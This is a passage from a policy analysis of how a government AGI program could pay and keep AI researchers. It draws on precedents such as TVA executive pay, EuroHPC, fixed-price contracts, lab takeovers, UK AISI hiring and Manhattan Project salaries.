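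The next chief executive, Mike Skaggs, nonetheless earns far less than Moul did. Dassow (2026) reported in *TVA CEO pay lowest it's ever been as revenue tops $14B* that Skaggs has a salary of $500,000 and can earn another $499,000 in performance pay, the lowest total since Congress created the post in 2006. That total is almost twice the limit Trump wanted and less than a tenth of what Lyash made. The board kept the package for 2027 and made Skaggs permanent chief two days later, according to Everett (2026) in *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA*.

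TVA did fill the job at the lower pay, so a supporter of pay limits can reasonably cite this case. But Skaggs had already worked at one of TVA's nuclear plants, and a utility executive doesn't have several trillion-dollar companies bidding for him. The case is better evidence of how quickly a president can cut pay at a government corporation than of what researchers would accept.

An AGI program would be more exposed than TVA to this kind of pressure. TVA took in $14.2 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, almost all from selling electricity. A program with few customers would depend on money from Congress, which could attach a pay limit to any spending bill. In exchange for market pay, the government gives up direct control over individual salaries, though the president still nominates the board members who set them.

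### A European Joint Undertaking

Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a partnership with its own legal identity that the EU can create for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that CFG commissioned, compared it with the legal models of the original CERN and several other bodies. A Joint Undertaking can take private money, admit countries outside the EU and set its own employment conditions. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers for European researchers, was operating 10 months after it was proposed. A new treaty organization like CERN usually takes years to set up.

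The governments that set up EuroHPC could have given it freedom over pay, but its founding regulation puts its staff under the same employment rules as Commission officials. Petropoulos and colleagues call these restrictions voluntary and warn that a "CERN for AI" must avoid them. They were voluntary only for the governments, because EuroHPC's managers can't waive the regulation. The crucial decision on pay at a European lab would therefore be made in its founding rules, before it had a director or any staff.

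EuroHPC has had serious trouble hiring. The European Court of Auditors' report for 2023 noted that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 more people, for a total of 36. CFG's lab would need 3,000. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and the scarcity of specialists, so better pay alone might not have solved the problem.

A Joint Undertaking bound by the EU pay scale could not pay CFG's average of €500,000, almost three times the top salary offered to the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Its founding regulation would have to exempt it from the scale, and the member governments would have to let people they don't employ set pay. Petropoulos and colleagues want the regulation to divide hiring responsibilities clearly between the board and the executive director, because vague governance caused many of EuroHPC's administrative problems.

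### A fixed-price contract

A state can also buy a result from a frontier lab, such as a model that passes agreed tests, and let the lab set its staff's pay. The reimbursement cap applies only when the price is based on the lab's costs, so it has no effect if several labs compete or the lab charges a commercial price. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a fixed-amount agreement worth up to $200 million for AI prototypes, and OpenAI didn't need government approval for its researchers' salaries.

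A fixed price also gives the lab a reason to hire the best people. Suppose a lab agrees to deliver a model for $10 billion and expects to spend $9 billion of that on compute. If a researcher who costs $50 million saves 1% of the compute, the lab saves $90 million and is $40 million better off. Under a contract that reimburses costs, the government would keep the $90 million, and the lab would have to cover almost all of the researcher's pay itself.

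No one knows what AGI will cost or exactly how to test for it, so a lab would demand a large premium to build it at a fixed price, or would refuse. Boeing has lost about $2 billion on Starliner, a crew capsule it agreed to build for NASA at a fixed price, even though engineers had been building crew capsules since the 1960s. The state could instead pay in stages as models reach set levels of performance, but this has the same drawback as milestone prizes for staff.

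The state would also lose most of its control over how the lab does the work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, and a board with binding authority over new training runs. A contract could include both, but the lab would want compensation for idle chips. If it spread the $9 billion of compute evenly over a year, each day of a full pause would cost about $25 million. When the contract ended, the lab would keep the researchers and much of what they had learned.

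### Taking over the labs

If the government bought a lab and left it as a separate company, the staff could stay on the same payroll. As a precedent, the US government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in 2008, and the following year a Treasury official approved a pay package of up to $10.5 million a year for its new chief executive.

Legislators can tighten such arrangements later, as they did at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under federal control. In 2015 their regulator let them raise their chief executives' pay to $4 million, and within months Congress cut it back to $600,000.

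A takeover would give the state more control than any contract, including the power to replace the managers, stop a training run or end commercial sales. But the state would give up discretion over the wage bill, because the researchers already have contracts and stock, and cutting either could drive them away. A takeover is also an extremely expensive way to get around pay law. Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion equals more than 12 years of the Manhattan-sized compute budget. The state could avoid the purchase and leave the labs as employers by compelling contracts under the Defense Production Act.

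Merging several labs would remove some of the competition that raises pay. The researcher in the earlier example, who is worth $500 million a year to one lab and $100 million to another, can get slightly more than $100 million while the two compete. If the state owned both labs, the researcher's best outside offer might be, say, $10 million from a trading firm, and the state could keep the researcher for slightly more than that.

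Private labs can't legally agree not to recruit each other's engineers. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that they had done so.

Economists call a single buyer of labor a monopsonist. If it pays similar people the same, it has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more person, so it hires fewer people and pays each of them less than their work is worth. Let *V* be the value of a worker's yearly output and *ε* the elasticity of labor supply, meaning the percentage by which the staff grows when pay rises by 1%. The pay that leaves the employer with the largest surplus is:

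*V* × *ε*/(1 + *ε*)

Pay is 80% of what the work is worth at an elasticity of 4, and half at an elasticity of 1. The elasticity is low when people have nowhere else to work.

A 20% pay cut at a merged program of 15,000 people, with Anthropic's average cost per person, would save $3.8 billion a year if nobody left. The program would keep 89% of its staff after the cut if the elasticity of labor supply were a constant 0.5, but only 41% if it were 4. A program racing to build AGI would lose far more from such departures than it saved, so it could use its power as a single buyer of labor to cut pay only if its researchers had few alternatives.

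Researchers would probably have several other bidders. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind merged, Meta could still bid, and investors could fund startups for researchers who left. California, where many of them live, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Foreign labs could bid too. Chinese companies already pay a handful of people more than $14 million a year, and a foreign government might offer much more to someone who knew how the American program trained its models.

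Government control over compute might reduce what domestic labs offer researchers. In the earlier calculation, a researcher's ideas were worth $62.5 million a year to a lab that spent $50 billion on compute. If the government claimed most of the country's chips and left that lab with $5 billion worth, the same researcher would be worth $6.25 million a year to it. The state could then pay less without owning every lab. Foreign labs with their own chips could still make the same offers.

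### Secondments and part-time commissions

A state can also borrow people while their employers continue to pay them. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They included Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. They kept their jobs and were to serve about 120 hours a year.

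If all 120 hours count as paid four-hour training periods, a new lieutenant colonel earns one month's basic pay for them, or about $6,700 at 2025 rates. Bosworth earns about $25 million a year at Meta, so the Army gets his advice almost for free. But it gets so little of his time that a hundred such officers would provide only 12,000 hours a year, roughly the work of six full-time employees.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, federal agencies can borrow staff for longer from universities, nonprofits and state governments and reimburse their usual salaries. The National Science Foundation has used it to hire professors as program directors. Its inspector general found in 2013 that the best-paid of them earned about $301,000, well above the federal executive limit at the time. Companies can't lend staff under this law, so a public AGI program could use it to borrow academic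 researchers but not frontier-lab employees.

The US Tech Force's managers, who take leave from their companies and keep their stock, are a closer model for the labs. The weakness of all these loans is that researchers expect to return to their original employer. The government loses continuity, and the lab may recall its best people just when the program needs them.

### The political objection

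All these routes would use public money to make some people rich, and those at the top very rich. The White House objected to TVA's pay because "excessive compensation at federally owned corporations undermines public confidence". It compared TVA's executives with the president, who earns $400,000, and the highest-paid governor, who earns about $254,000.

An AGI program would be much harder to defend. A researcher on $50 million a year would earn 125 times as much as the president, and 20 such researchers would cost $1 billion a year. Many would already be millionaires from their company stock. Taxpayers who fear losing their jobs to AI would be paying these salaries to the people who build it. The government would also be using contractors or a special corporation to avoid pay limits that apply to its own doctors, judges and weapons scientists.

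Voters' anger can quickly turn into legislation. In March 2009, six months after its rescue, AIG paid $165 million in bonuses, and within days the House of Representatives voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90%. The Senate never passed the bill. The bonuses totaled less than a year's pay for four researchers at $50 million each. A recruit who had given up unvested stock for a government promise would have good reason to worry about a similar vote.

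Existing staff would have the same complaint as the NIST physicist in the earlier example. If the program asked for help from a national laboratory physicist who had spent 20 years working on nuclear weapons, an appeal to public service would sound insincere.

Supporters of higher pay can reply that the government already pays for contractor staff who earn more than its officials. Its cap on reimbursing contractors for an employee's pay is 1.7 times the president's salary and applies across the government. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *It's a bad idea to cap Tennessee Valley Authority salaries* adds that TVA competes for staff with large private utilities rather than with other federal agencies. This argument is stronger for AI, where the competitors are richer and researchers change jobs more often. If a researcher on $50 million a year saves the Manhattan-sized program even 0.1%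 of its compute, taxpayers save more than the researcher's pay.

This is a good defense of paying researchers several hundred thousand dollars, because Congress has accepted such amounts for years, but it is weak for the largest packages. A package of $50 million a year is 72 times the cap, and no federal contractor or corporation described here has paid anyone close to that much. The savings argument also depends on predicting which researchers will produce the savings, which even the labs can't do reliably.

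A fixed-price contract would attract the least attention because the salaries would stay private. This is politically convenient, but taxpayers would still fund the salaries through the contract price and would have less chance to object. A government corporation that published its pay, as the Tennessee Valley Authority does, would have to defend that pay publicly and might not succeed.

Raising other people's pay could reduce the resentment. The Washington Examiner piece predicts that TVA's proposed limit would lower the pay of 3,000 to 4,000 employees, because salaries further down would have to stay below those at the top. Conversely, higher pay for AI researchers could push other salaries up. If the Energy Department gave a 10% raise to the 40,000 people in the Genesis Mission, and they cost an average of $200,000 each (an invented figure), it would spend another $800 million a year,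 almost as much as the 20 very large packages would cost.

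## Whether researchers would join, and stay, for less money

A government could probably fill a core team of a few hundred with people who accept much less than frontier-lab pay, but a lab of 4,000 would be far harder to staff that way. Britain has hired more than 100 technical staff at advertised salaries no higher than a sixth of Anthropic's average. But in the best-known study of whether scientists accept lower pay for work they prefer, the average discount was 25%, whereas an average Anthropic employee who moved to the top of the General Schedule would take an 84% pay cut.

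### Researchers who took a pay cut

The top advertised salary at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025 was £145,000. Its technical staff nonetheless include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to AISI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in June 2026. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. She has stayed in government, which gave her two further posts in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

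Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to join the institute in December 2023 and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called the job his favorite so far and said the institute was the first organization he had worked for where everyone took AI so seriously.

These hires show that some lab researchers will work for a government at a fraction of their former pay. But the institute studies and tests other people's models, and many of its staff joined because they worry about what AI could do. A program that raced to build AGI might put off the same people. The institute's whole technical staff would also fill only about a fifth of a 500-person core team.

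The researchers who refused Meta's offers are limited evidence that people would join a public program for less money. A researcher who earns $5 million a year and turns down $50 million values her colleagues, her project or her own company's prospects more than another $45 million, but she may still be unwilling to work for $200,000.

Congress's auditors found that about 35% of the people whom certain federal agencies hired in 1987–88 under special pay rules for hard-to-fill technical jobs took a pay cut, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*. Some gave up more than $20,000, or roughly $55,000 in today's money. One auditor suggested job security and less strenuous work as possible reasons. The 35% figure leaves out everyone who refused a job because of the pay, and even the larger cuts were small compared with the $1 million a year that an average Anthropic employee would lose.

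### The price of preferred work

It is hard to measure how much pay scientists will give up for freedom. The best ones often get both higher salaries and more freedom, so a simple comparison between scientists could suggest that they give up nothing. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and comparing the offers each person received, which removes differences in ability between people.

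On average, firms that let their scientists publish offered 25% less pay. The result held when Stern left out academic jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person.

Later research has asked scientists directly how much extra pay they would need to give up publishing. Some would give it up for nothing, while others want a large premium, so an average discount can hide a small group who would accept far less pay to be able to publish. Stern's method gave less encouraging results when applied to MIT graduates choosing between startups and established firms. The firm's reputation, the impact of the work and job security affected which job they took, but did not explain most of the difference in pay.

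A 25% discount on Anthropic's average would leave $900,000, more than four times the General Schedule ceiling. Accepting low public pay would therefore be a much larger sacrifice than the one Stern measured, and the researchers making it have different alternatives from the people Stern studied.

Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested whether low public pay selects for dedication, as its defenders sometimes argue. In 2011, the Mexican government was hiring community development agents for some of the country's poorest areas. The researchers randomly chose some recruitment sites to advertise 5,000 pesos a month, while the others advertised 3,750. The higher salary drew applicants with higher test scores and previous earnings, who were at least as motivated to do public service. It also made people more likely to accept a job offer.

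The experiment implied an elasticity of labor supply of about 2. The table applies this elasticity, and a much lower one of 0.5, to Anthropic's average pay of $1.2 million a year before benefits. It shows how many of the people who would join a public program at that pay would still join for less.

| Yearly pay | Cut from Anthropic's average | Still willing, elasticity 0.5 | Still willing, elasticity 2 |
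|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (General Schedule ceiling) | 84% | 41% | 3% |
| $400,000 (highest critical position pay approved) | 67% | 58% | 11% |
| $695,000 (contractor reimbursement cap) | 42% | 76% | 34% |
| $900,000 (Stern's discount) | 25% | 87% | 56% |

Suppose, far too generously, that all 13,300 people in Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's planned one would join at full lab pay. If they respond to pay as strongly as the Mexican applicants did, with an elasticity of 2, about 360 would accept the General Schedule ceiling, too few for a core team of 500. About 4,500 would accept contractor pay of $695,000, enough for a lab of 4,000 if they had the right skills. That is about 12 times as many as would accept civil service pay, but only a third of those who would join at full lab pay. The table is a rough guide at best, because the Mexican salaries differed by only a third and the jobs had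 little in common with AI research.

### Turnover and the pull of industry

Government teams also have to keep the people they hire. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the British institute, left the civil service in 2024 after working for about 18 months on the government's AI capacity, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). AISI's *Careers* now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, who was a research director, as former staff.

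Pay doesn't seem to explain Irving's departure. He left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Researchers from the institute's alignment team also helped start Resolution, a nonprofit in the same field. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* offers pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but rules out matching the labs' equity. So even for researchers who care less about money, a government has to compete with nonprofits that have fewer rules.

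Matt Clifford resigned as chair of another public research body, the British agency ARIA, over a possible conflict of interest with a role at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). A chair doesn't do the research, so his resignation is weak evidence of what scientists will accept, but it does show how hard it is for the same people to advise both a government and a lab.

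Turnover is high in AI, and Meta lost more research scientists than it hired in one recent year. Irving spent about two years in his post, which is not short by the field's standards. Still, a four-year program with similar turnover would have to replace many of its leaders at least once, and each one who left would take some knowledge of how its models work.

Some of the frustration in government comes from personnel rules. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, AISI staff member Wallich said that rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff, and that standard panel interviews and hiding applicants' names can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills. A program could fix these problems without raising pay.

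The career choices of new researchers are less encouraging for a public program. Stanford's AI Index found that in 2011 about 41% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry and a similar share into academia. By 2022 about 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. Government usually drew about 1%. Universities also lost established AI professors to companies. Companies offered more compute as well as more money, so we can't tell from these figures which mattered more. Most government jobs in those years lacked the ample compute that a Manhattan-sized public program would have.

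Many researchers also object to particular kinds of government work. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. A majority strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but far fewer objected to work on military logistics. The respondents trusted international and scientific organizations much more than national militaries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a smaller survey of American AI professionals, in which only about a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon AI projects.

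Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that 856 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter in 2026 asking their companies not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The OpenAI signatories were about 2% of the company's staff. Others may have agreed without signing, but the letter is poor evidence that employees would generally refuse to work with the government. It suggests that the program's purpose would affect recruitment more than public ownership would.

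### Pay on the Manhattan Project

One of the Manhattan Project's main pay rules was to match what scientists already earned, so the project doesn't prove that they will do urgent national work for modest pay. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, paid many recruits on a "no loss, no gain" principle. Professors' salaries normally covered ten months, so the laboratory paid them twelve-tenths of that amount for a full year. A professor who had earned $4,000 received $4,800.

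Younger scientists were paid on a different scale, which the government's wartime research office based on their degrees and the years since they had earned them. The two systems produced obvious inequities. People from industry earned more than people from universities, and technicians hired at local market rates often earned more than young scientists. The laboratory proposed a plan for raises in June 1943, but it wasn't approved until February 1944. The plan offered no increases above $400 a month.

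Wartime federal wage controls limited what other employers could offer, so scientists at Los Alamos had fewer chances to leave for better pay. Most of the scientific and technical staff were under 30 and could be drafted. From February 1944 the War Department refused to defer men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors, so the Army inducted them and sent them back to the laboratory in uniform. When the war ended, about 1,600 young scientists and technicians there were soldiers and could not resign to take another job.

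Senior scientists were easier to find. The laboratory needed few of them, its leaders usually knew them already, and many were eager to join.

Los Alamos's pay system broke down once other employers could compete for its scientists. After Japan surrendered in August 1945, other institutions made "eager offers", and the laboratory repeatedly waived its salary rules. By February 1946 it had a new, more generous scale. Some scientists still stayed for less than they could earn elsewhere, because they liked the work, believed the country needed it, felt loyal to the laboratory or loved the New Mexico landscape. The laboratory had to pay a premium for work on the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, which few scientists wanted to do.

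A "no loss" rule today would mean paying the average Anthropic employee $1.2 million a year, and more to anyone whose old stock awards had risen in value. To make the rule as cheap as it was in the 1940s, the government would have to freeze pay, including stock, at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals, and it still couldn't stop foreign labs from bidding for researchers.

### Costs that higher pay may not offset

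A US Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. If a program hired 200 people a month and all of them needed a clearance before they could start, about 1,600 recruits would be waiting at any time. Some could do unclassified work in the meantime, and those still at a lab would receive more of their stock. Higher pay would persuade more recruits to wait but wouldn't shorten the investigation.

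According to AISI, the security clearance needed for many British government jobs usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every post at the institute needs clearance. Wallich warned that clearance rules can keep foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings, which would be a serious problem for a program whose most important work was secret.

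**Citizenship.** The United States normally grants full security clearances only to citizens, and a large share of its best AI researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The country of a first degree doesn't always match nationality, and many of the researchers educated abroad have since become US citizens. As a hypothetical example, if all of the US-educated researchers and half of the others were citizens, a citizens-only program could recruit from about two thirds of the total.

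A less restrictive policy is possible. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. An American contractor-operated laboratory could also employ foreigners on unclassified research, though it would have to deny them access to the most sensitive models.

The private labs may not stay exempt. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Cowen's *A Dangerous Turn in AI* says the only practical way to comply was to take both models down altogether. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both. If such orders became permanent, the American labs would lose their foreign researchers too, so a public program would no longer be at a disadvantage in hiring them.

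**Secrecy.** If researchers accept 25% less pay to be able to publish, an employer that forbids publishing has to pay a third more to offer them an equally good job. This premium may be small for people from frontier labs, who already keep much of their work secret. Restrictions on private life could be harder to accept. Until the fall of 1944, Los Alamos staff could not travel beyond the local area or see outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in an emergency. Military censors read their mail. Despite the security risk, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, kept a weekly colloquium where any scientist could learn about the whole project. It served more to give people a sense of common effort than to share information efficiently.

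**Relocation.** Los Alamos never had enough housing, and the shortage made it harder to hire and keep staff throughout the war. An AGI program could afford to build houses, but it couldn't easily replace a spouse's job or a family's friends. Irving's return to California shows that even someone who loves a government job may leave it to live somewhere else. A site in the Bay Area would spare many staff a move, but it would make it easier for the labs to recruit them from the program.

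**Political risk.** Relations between the government and a lab can deteriorate within weeks. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, then designated the company a supply chain risk, according to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. A researcher who joined a public program in 2027 would have to consider that a new president will take office in January 2029. The government could set aside her salary in advance, but it couldn't promise that the next president would want the same program or use its results in a way she accepts.

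### Compute and purpose

Compute is the strongest attraction a large program could offer. With Berg and Ho's $122 billion a year, a staff of 4,000 would have about $30 million of compute per person, four times what Anthropic's staff has at its third-quarter rate. Researchers could run experiments that their former employers would have turned down as too expensive. Even if all of its non-staff budget counted as compute, the European plan would have only about $3.4 million per person, less than half of Anthropic's figure. Europe would struggle to compete with the American labs on compute as well as on pay.

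Even the American advantage would take time to appear, because a new program would have to wait for chips and data centers unless it took them from existing labs. Its first recruits might have less compute than they were used to.

AISI offers other benefits that cost little, such as early access to models from several labs, opportunities to publish, and freedom from pressure to ship products. It also pays 28.97% of base salary into each employee's pension, but base salary is less than half of the top package, so this adds at most about £21,000 a year. That is generous for a public employer but replaces very little of the stock an employee would receive at a frontier lab.

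The program's purpose could attract some researchers and drive others away. Chessen and Martell's civilian program would probably recruit more easily than a secret military one, given what researchers say about militaries and weapons. Someone who believes that competition makes private labs cut corners on safety might join a public program to slow the race, but would have little reason to join one whose stated aim was to win it. A government that relied on the program's purpose to keep its wage bill low would therefore have less freedom to change that purpose later.

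### After a takeover

After a takeover, the researchers would already be there, but they could still quit. The Defense Production Act applies to companies and can't compel their researchers to stay. A draft could force people to work, as it did at Los Alamos, but Congress would first have to restore it. It would also be a poor way to get original ideas from someone who wanted to leave.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in June 2026 that the US government could not nationalize the labs "and then proceed to run them effectively". His Marginal Revolution post about the order against Anthropic, *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, listed this among several limits on the government's power. Others were that the government needs the companies to stay in business, wants their stock market listings to go well and has to keep the United States ahead of China. Cowen added that the order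 had made it harder to recruit foreigners, who make up a significant share of the labs' best staff.

The post doesn't explain why the government would run the labs badly, but Cowen had given reasons in March. He argued that nationalization would hand the lead to competitors, because private companies built the strongest models and governments have usually failed to scale up advanced software projects (TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026)).

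This is a strong argument against putting civil servants in charge of a lab. It is weaker against a takeover that leaves the managers, pay and daily work unchanged, which the government could choose if it mainly wanted control over what the lab builds. The harder problem is tacit knowledge, what people know from experience but haven't written down. The government would own the code and model weights, but it might lose the ability to improve them if the people who knew which experiments had failed, and why, left.

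The AI commentator Andrew Curran replied that if AI systems could design experiments, run them and interpret the results, the government would need the models and the compute but few of the staff, so a mass resignation would do little harm.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. AI agents in 2026 were still poor at choosing questions and judging answers. Suppose a takeover drove away enough researchers to slow a lab to 60% of its former speed, an invented figure, until full automation made up for their absence. If automation took one year to arrive, the lab would lose about five months of progress. If it took three years, the lab would lose more than 14 months, and a rival that had been six months behind would have overtaken it. A government that expected automation soon would also have a reason to delay a takeover, because the lab would need its staff less each month.

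Curran's argument may also affect the pay researchers demand. A researcher who expects AI to replace her in two years has only those two years to earn a lab salary, so she may be less willing to accept public pay in the hope of returning to a lab later. If she also believes those two years will determine whether AGI is safe, she may care more about who controls the work than about money.
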